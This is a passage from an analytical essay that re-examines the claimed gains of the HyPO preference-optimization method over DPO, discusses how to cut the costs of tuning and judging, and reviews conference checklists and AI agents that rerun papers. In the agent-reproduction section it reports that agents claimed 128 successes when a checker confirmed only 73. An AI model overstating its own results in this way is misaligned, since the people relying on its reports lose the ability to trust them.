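|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 |
| HyPO's changed loss alone | 28.8 |
| Changed loss and margin | 29.3 |
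| SimPO | 30.7 |
| TR-DPO, the best baseline | 31.8 |
| Changed loss and better reference | 33.2 |
| Full HyPO | 34.7 |

The reported gain over DPO is 10.4 points. The paper's introduction gives a 41.2% average relative improvement, which is the mean of twelve ratios across models and tests. The largest ratio, 76%, comes from a six-point rise on Arena-Hard, from 7.9 to 13.9.

The comparison includes several strong and recent baselines, and full HyPO beats the best one in each of the four model setups by 0.5 to 4.4 points. Yuan and colleagues state that they left out online methods. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, DPO with the same SimPO-trained reference and the same margin. Pan and colleagues' Pre-DPO is close to that baseline, but the HyPO paper cites it without running it. The omission matters because the changed loss alone accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points in the paper's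 ablation.

The team tried four settings for each method, combining two learning rates with two values of β, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, which is an unreliable guide to chat quality. The 4.5-point comparison seems to have used a single setting for both methods, taken from an earlier DPO recipe. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best β for DPO on a closely related model was 0.003, lower than either value in this search, so a lower β may have improved DPO's results.

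Other groups' scores help to check the baselines. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports DPO and SimPO for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, and Qu and colleagues report them for the SFT model:

| Source | DPO, from SFT model | SimPO, from SFT model | DPO, from chat model | SimPO, from chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 24.3 | 30.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 |
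| Meng and colleagues | 18.2 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Qu and colleagues | 19.2 | 19.7 | – | – |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | – | – | 41.8 | 44.0 |

The chat-model baselines agree within two points. This check only works if the preference data match. With newer labels for the same chat model, DPO scores 48.2 in the results that Li and Xu took from the SimPO paper. The baselines that start from the SFT model score 5 to 11 points higher than elsewhere, so they don't look weak, but the difference has no obvious explanation. Something in this training or testing setup probably raises every score, including HyPO's. Comparing HyPO's 34.7 with Meng and colleagues' DPO score would therefore show a false gain of 16.5 points.

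Another warning sign in the appendix is that the team trained with DeepSpeed and moved the optimizer to main memory. In versions from September 2024 on, a bug in that option discarded most of each batch. But the team got matching results in some configurations that didn't use it, so the bug probably did no harm.

GPT-4 Turbo judged every model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO leads SimPO by 7.9 points in raw win rate but by only 0.5 after length correction, so length probably explains most of the lead. The result tables have no error bars. The judge preferred the model with the changed loss to the DPO model 55.9% of the time in a direct comparison on AlpacaEval's prompts, which is more than three standard errors above 50%. This establishes the judge's preference between these two trained models, but not whether it would hold for new training runs. The ablation averages also imply that the changed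 loss alone beats DPO by about 3.9 points on the chat model, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates.

The estimate below is for the changed loss alone, since that is the paper's main idea:

| Term | Points | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gain of full HyPO over DPO | 10.4 | – | Published |
| Better reference and margin, which DPO did not get | −5.9 | – | Published ablation |
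| DPO's borrowed settings | −1.0 | −2 to 0 | Assumed |
| Extra tries while designing the method | −0.5 | −1 to 0 | Assumed |
| Judge bias left after length correction | −0.5 | −1 to 0 | Assumed |
| Chance | 0 | −2 to +2 | Calculated, with two assumed inputs |
| **True advantage of the changed loss** | **2.5** | **0 to 5** | |

The 4.5-point lead has a standard error of 2.7, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between the models' verdicts and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs. The similar result on the chat model reduces the standard error to about 2, and the final range covers roughly one standard error on each side. A more trusting reader could set the three assumed deductions to zero and get 4.5 points. That is still less than half of the headline gain, and the reduction to 4.5 is based on the paper's own numbers. Someone who adopts all of HyPO may well gain more than 2.5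 points over plain DPO, but might get much of that by giving DPO a better reference.

### Saving on training

Stopping weak settings early is the most dependable way to save compute. In Mahadik and colleagues' study, the ranking of DPO settings was already informative 30% of the way through training. A team could therefore run twelve settings to that point and finish only the best three, using the compute of 5.7 full runs instead of 12. The early ranking is good enough to shorten the list, but often not to identify the best setting. Software that chooses each new setting from earlier results can also help. In simulations based on the study's runs, several such methods beat random search with the compute of about 16 full runs, but none did with the compute of two.

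Mahadik and colleagues also released the scores and training costs of all their runs, which took 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, or about $24,000 at two dollars an hour. Anyone about to tune DPO on a Qwen3 model can look up which learning rates failed. The release leaves out the trained models, so nobody can score their answers with a new judge. It also has only one seed per setting.

Downloading another group's trained models removes the need to train them, but a new judge may rank them very differently than the original judge did. When Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge the Llama-3-8B models from the SimPO study on Arena-Hard, every preference-trained model they tested scored below the SFT model. They dropped Arena-Hard from their main results.

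Shared baselines would let many papers reuse the same tuning work, but only if the papers use the same tests. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 defenses meant to preserve a model's safety training when customers fine-tune it. Over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense used. The paper's toolkit supplies common datasets, tests and default settings. The paper doesn't report how much compute this saves, but there is a precedent in research on neural network design. According to Hugging Face, the NAS-Bench-101 project used over 100 years of processor time to train networks in advance, so that later researchers could look up results instead of running experiments that take from one to more than 100 GPU-hours each. Researchers can look up only the networks that the project trained. A badly tuned shared baseline would also skew comparisons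 in every paper that relies on it.

### Saving on judging

An open-weight judge avoids the fee but still needs GPUs. Mahadik and colleagues' evaluations, which used two open judges and included many partly trained models, took 40% as many GPU-hours as the training. The two judges agreed on all but the smallest model, but they could still share a bias.

Human votes give some reason to trust LLM judges in general. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people compare ten models in blind tests. Chat benchmarks with LLM judges matched the human ratings best, and one of them, WildBench, had a correlation of 0.95. But the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, so people and LLM judges may agree partly because both favor longer answers.

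Smaller prompt sets can save far more. The tinyBenchmarks project cut a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, according to Hugging Face. That is accurate enough to discard a setting that trails by ten points, but not to separate two good methods. It makes sense to use few prompts in the early rounds of a search and the whole benchmark for the final models.

Researchers can also avoid paying for the same judging twice. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for evaluation results. If a group publishes the judge's verdict on every prompt, then until that judge is retired, the next paper can make a paired comparison with that baseline and save about $35 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

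### Fewer rivals, tuned well

Testing eight methods at one setting each takes as much compute as testing two methods at four settings each. The second plan supports a narrower claim with much better evidence. *AdaDPO* (2026) tests its new method and DPO at the same 16 combinations of learning rate and β. It reports that DPO scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, 42.9 to 41.5, with overlapping confidence intervals, and draws no conclusion from a 0.02-point lead on MT-Bench. These results can't show how AdaDPO compares with SimPO or PPO.

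A good control can be more informative than another competing method. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses a language model's annotations to choose a separate β for every training pair. It compares this with DPO at the best of three fixed values of β, and with a version that uses random values. If the random version did just as well, the annotations would be adding nothing.

A group with about $1,000 could combine these savings as follows, at the earlier prices of $1.85 per A100-hour and $10 per model on AlpacaEval 2:

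| Step | Compute, in full runs | Training (US dollars) | Judging (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train DPO and the new method at eight settings each for 30% of a run, and judge them on 200 separate prompts | 4.8 | 249 | 40 |
| Finish the best two settings of each and judge them on the same 200 prompts | 2.8 | 145 | 10 |
| Train the best setting of each with two more seeds | 4.0 | 207 | – |
| Train one control with three seeds | 3.0 | 155 | – |
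| Judge the nine final models on AlpacaEval 2 | – | – | 90 |
| Judge them again with another company's model | – | – | 90 |
| **Total** | **14.6** | **756** | **230** |

The whole plan costs $986 and takes a little over four days on four GPUs. A group with free access to a university cluster would pay only for the judging. The 200 prompts have to come from outside AlpacaEval, or the team would be tuning on the test set. For HyPO, the best control would be DPO with the SimPO-trained reference and the margin.

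If retraining moves each score by 1.5 points and the paired prompt error is 1.6 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2 points, so the plan can confirm a four-point lead but not a one-point lead. No plan at this price could confirm the 2.5 points estimated for HyPO's changed loss.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors must answer whether they specify their hyperparameters and how they chose them, whether they report error bars, and whether they state how much compute each experiment took. They may answer no if they explain why. Under the guidelines, they should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, asks authors about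 their hyperparameter search, their total computing budget, and whether a score comes from a single run. Neither checklist has a specific question about how many settings the authors tried for each baseline, which is the number a reader most needs.

Reviewers rarely verify the answers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Of the 87 papers that had code, only 8 had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between a paper's description and its code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 10% wrong or trivial, so most of the discrepancies are probably real.

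Compute reporting also falls short. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed to know how much compute the central result of each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers required, but they could take the figure directly from only 20 of the papers. They had often picked a smaller experiment than the paper's main one, so some of the other 80 may have reported their total compute. Neither study compares papers from before and after the checklists were introduced, so the checklists may still have improved reporting.

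NeurIPS has also made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) an official track this year, which gives researchers a reason to rerun other people's work. The challenge accepted 16 papers, while the 2025 conference alone produced more than 3,400, so volunteers can check only a tiny share.

### AI agents that rerun papers

AI agents could check far more results. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents one result to reproduce from each of the 100 papers, along with whatever the authors had released and enough GPU time. The agents claimed success in 128 of the 400 attempts, but a separate model that checked the logs confirmed 73.

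The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed success. Failed attempts used only 29% of their allowance on average, so lack of compute wasn't the main obstacle. A more common problem was that agents rewrote a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. To save money, the study left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the best current agents would probably do better.

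Agents have improved since early 2025, when the best one scored 21% on PaperBench, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). On a subset of that test, the best agent scored 27% and human researchers scored 41%. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small agent specifically for replication, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not seen. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), agents given better documentation, in the form of a structured record of the research, succeeded on 54.5% of hard reproduction tasks, up from 46.0%.

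Two larger efforts covered papers from ICML, another major conference, in 2026. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day public event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested, but different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

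Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) ("OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers") reports on SAI, a venture co-founded by a University of Chicago professor, which tried to rerun all 168 papers chosen for talks. It completed 105 and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only 8 of them. The median cost was about $8,900 per paper, far more than $66, largely because SAI tried to rerun whole papers, while Salunkhe and colleagues picked the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim. Many of SAI's failures came from missing files and broken software, so they don't show that the claims were false.

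Reproducing a paper doesn't show whether its baselines were well tuned. If a team ran its DPO baseline at a bad learning rate, an agent that follows the paper will get the same low score and report a successful reproduction. To find weak baselines, someone has to tell the agent to search for better baseline settings within a fixed budget.

Agents can evidently do that kind of work. In the first stage of Huang and colleagues' study, ten agents each had six days, up to 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for calls to other models to turn the same base model into an assistant. All ten succeeded without human help, and six used preference optimization. More compute didn't reliably bring better results. One agent stopped after 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two others that had each taken about 1,000. If agents can get another group's method running, researchers have one less good reason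 to leave it out of a comparison.

### Whether stricter standards exclude poorer groups

Stricter demands would hurt the groups with the least money most. According to Hugging Face, a lab that can fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model can no longer assume it can afford the benchmarks its field takes seriously. Testing six agents three times each on PaperBench would cost over $150,000. Most academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no budget for renting computers, so they might not be able to afford even the $986 plan. If reviewers required PPO, eight tuned rival methods and several seeds on four models, few universities could publish in this area.

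Authors can also meet a higher standard without running more experiments, by claiming less. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fully support the claim that their changed loss scored 4.5 points higher than DPO on one Llama model at one shared setting. A group that has the budget to test only two settings per method can say so, as Tsai and colleagues did, and readers will know how much weight to give the result. Authors need expensive comparisons only if they claim that their method beats existing ones in general.

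A paper that makes a narrower claim can still be rejected if reviewers prefer papers that announce a new best score. ACL Rolling Review already tells its reviewers that failing to beat the state of the art is not in itself a reason to reject a paper, but poorer groups can safely make narrower claims only where reviewers follow that advice.
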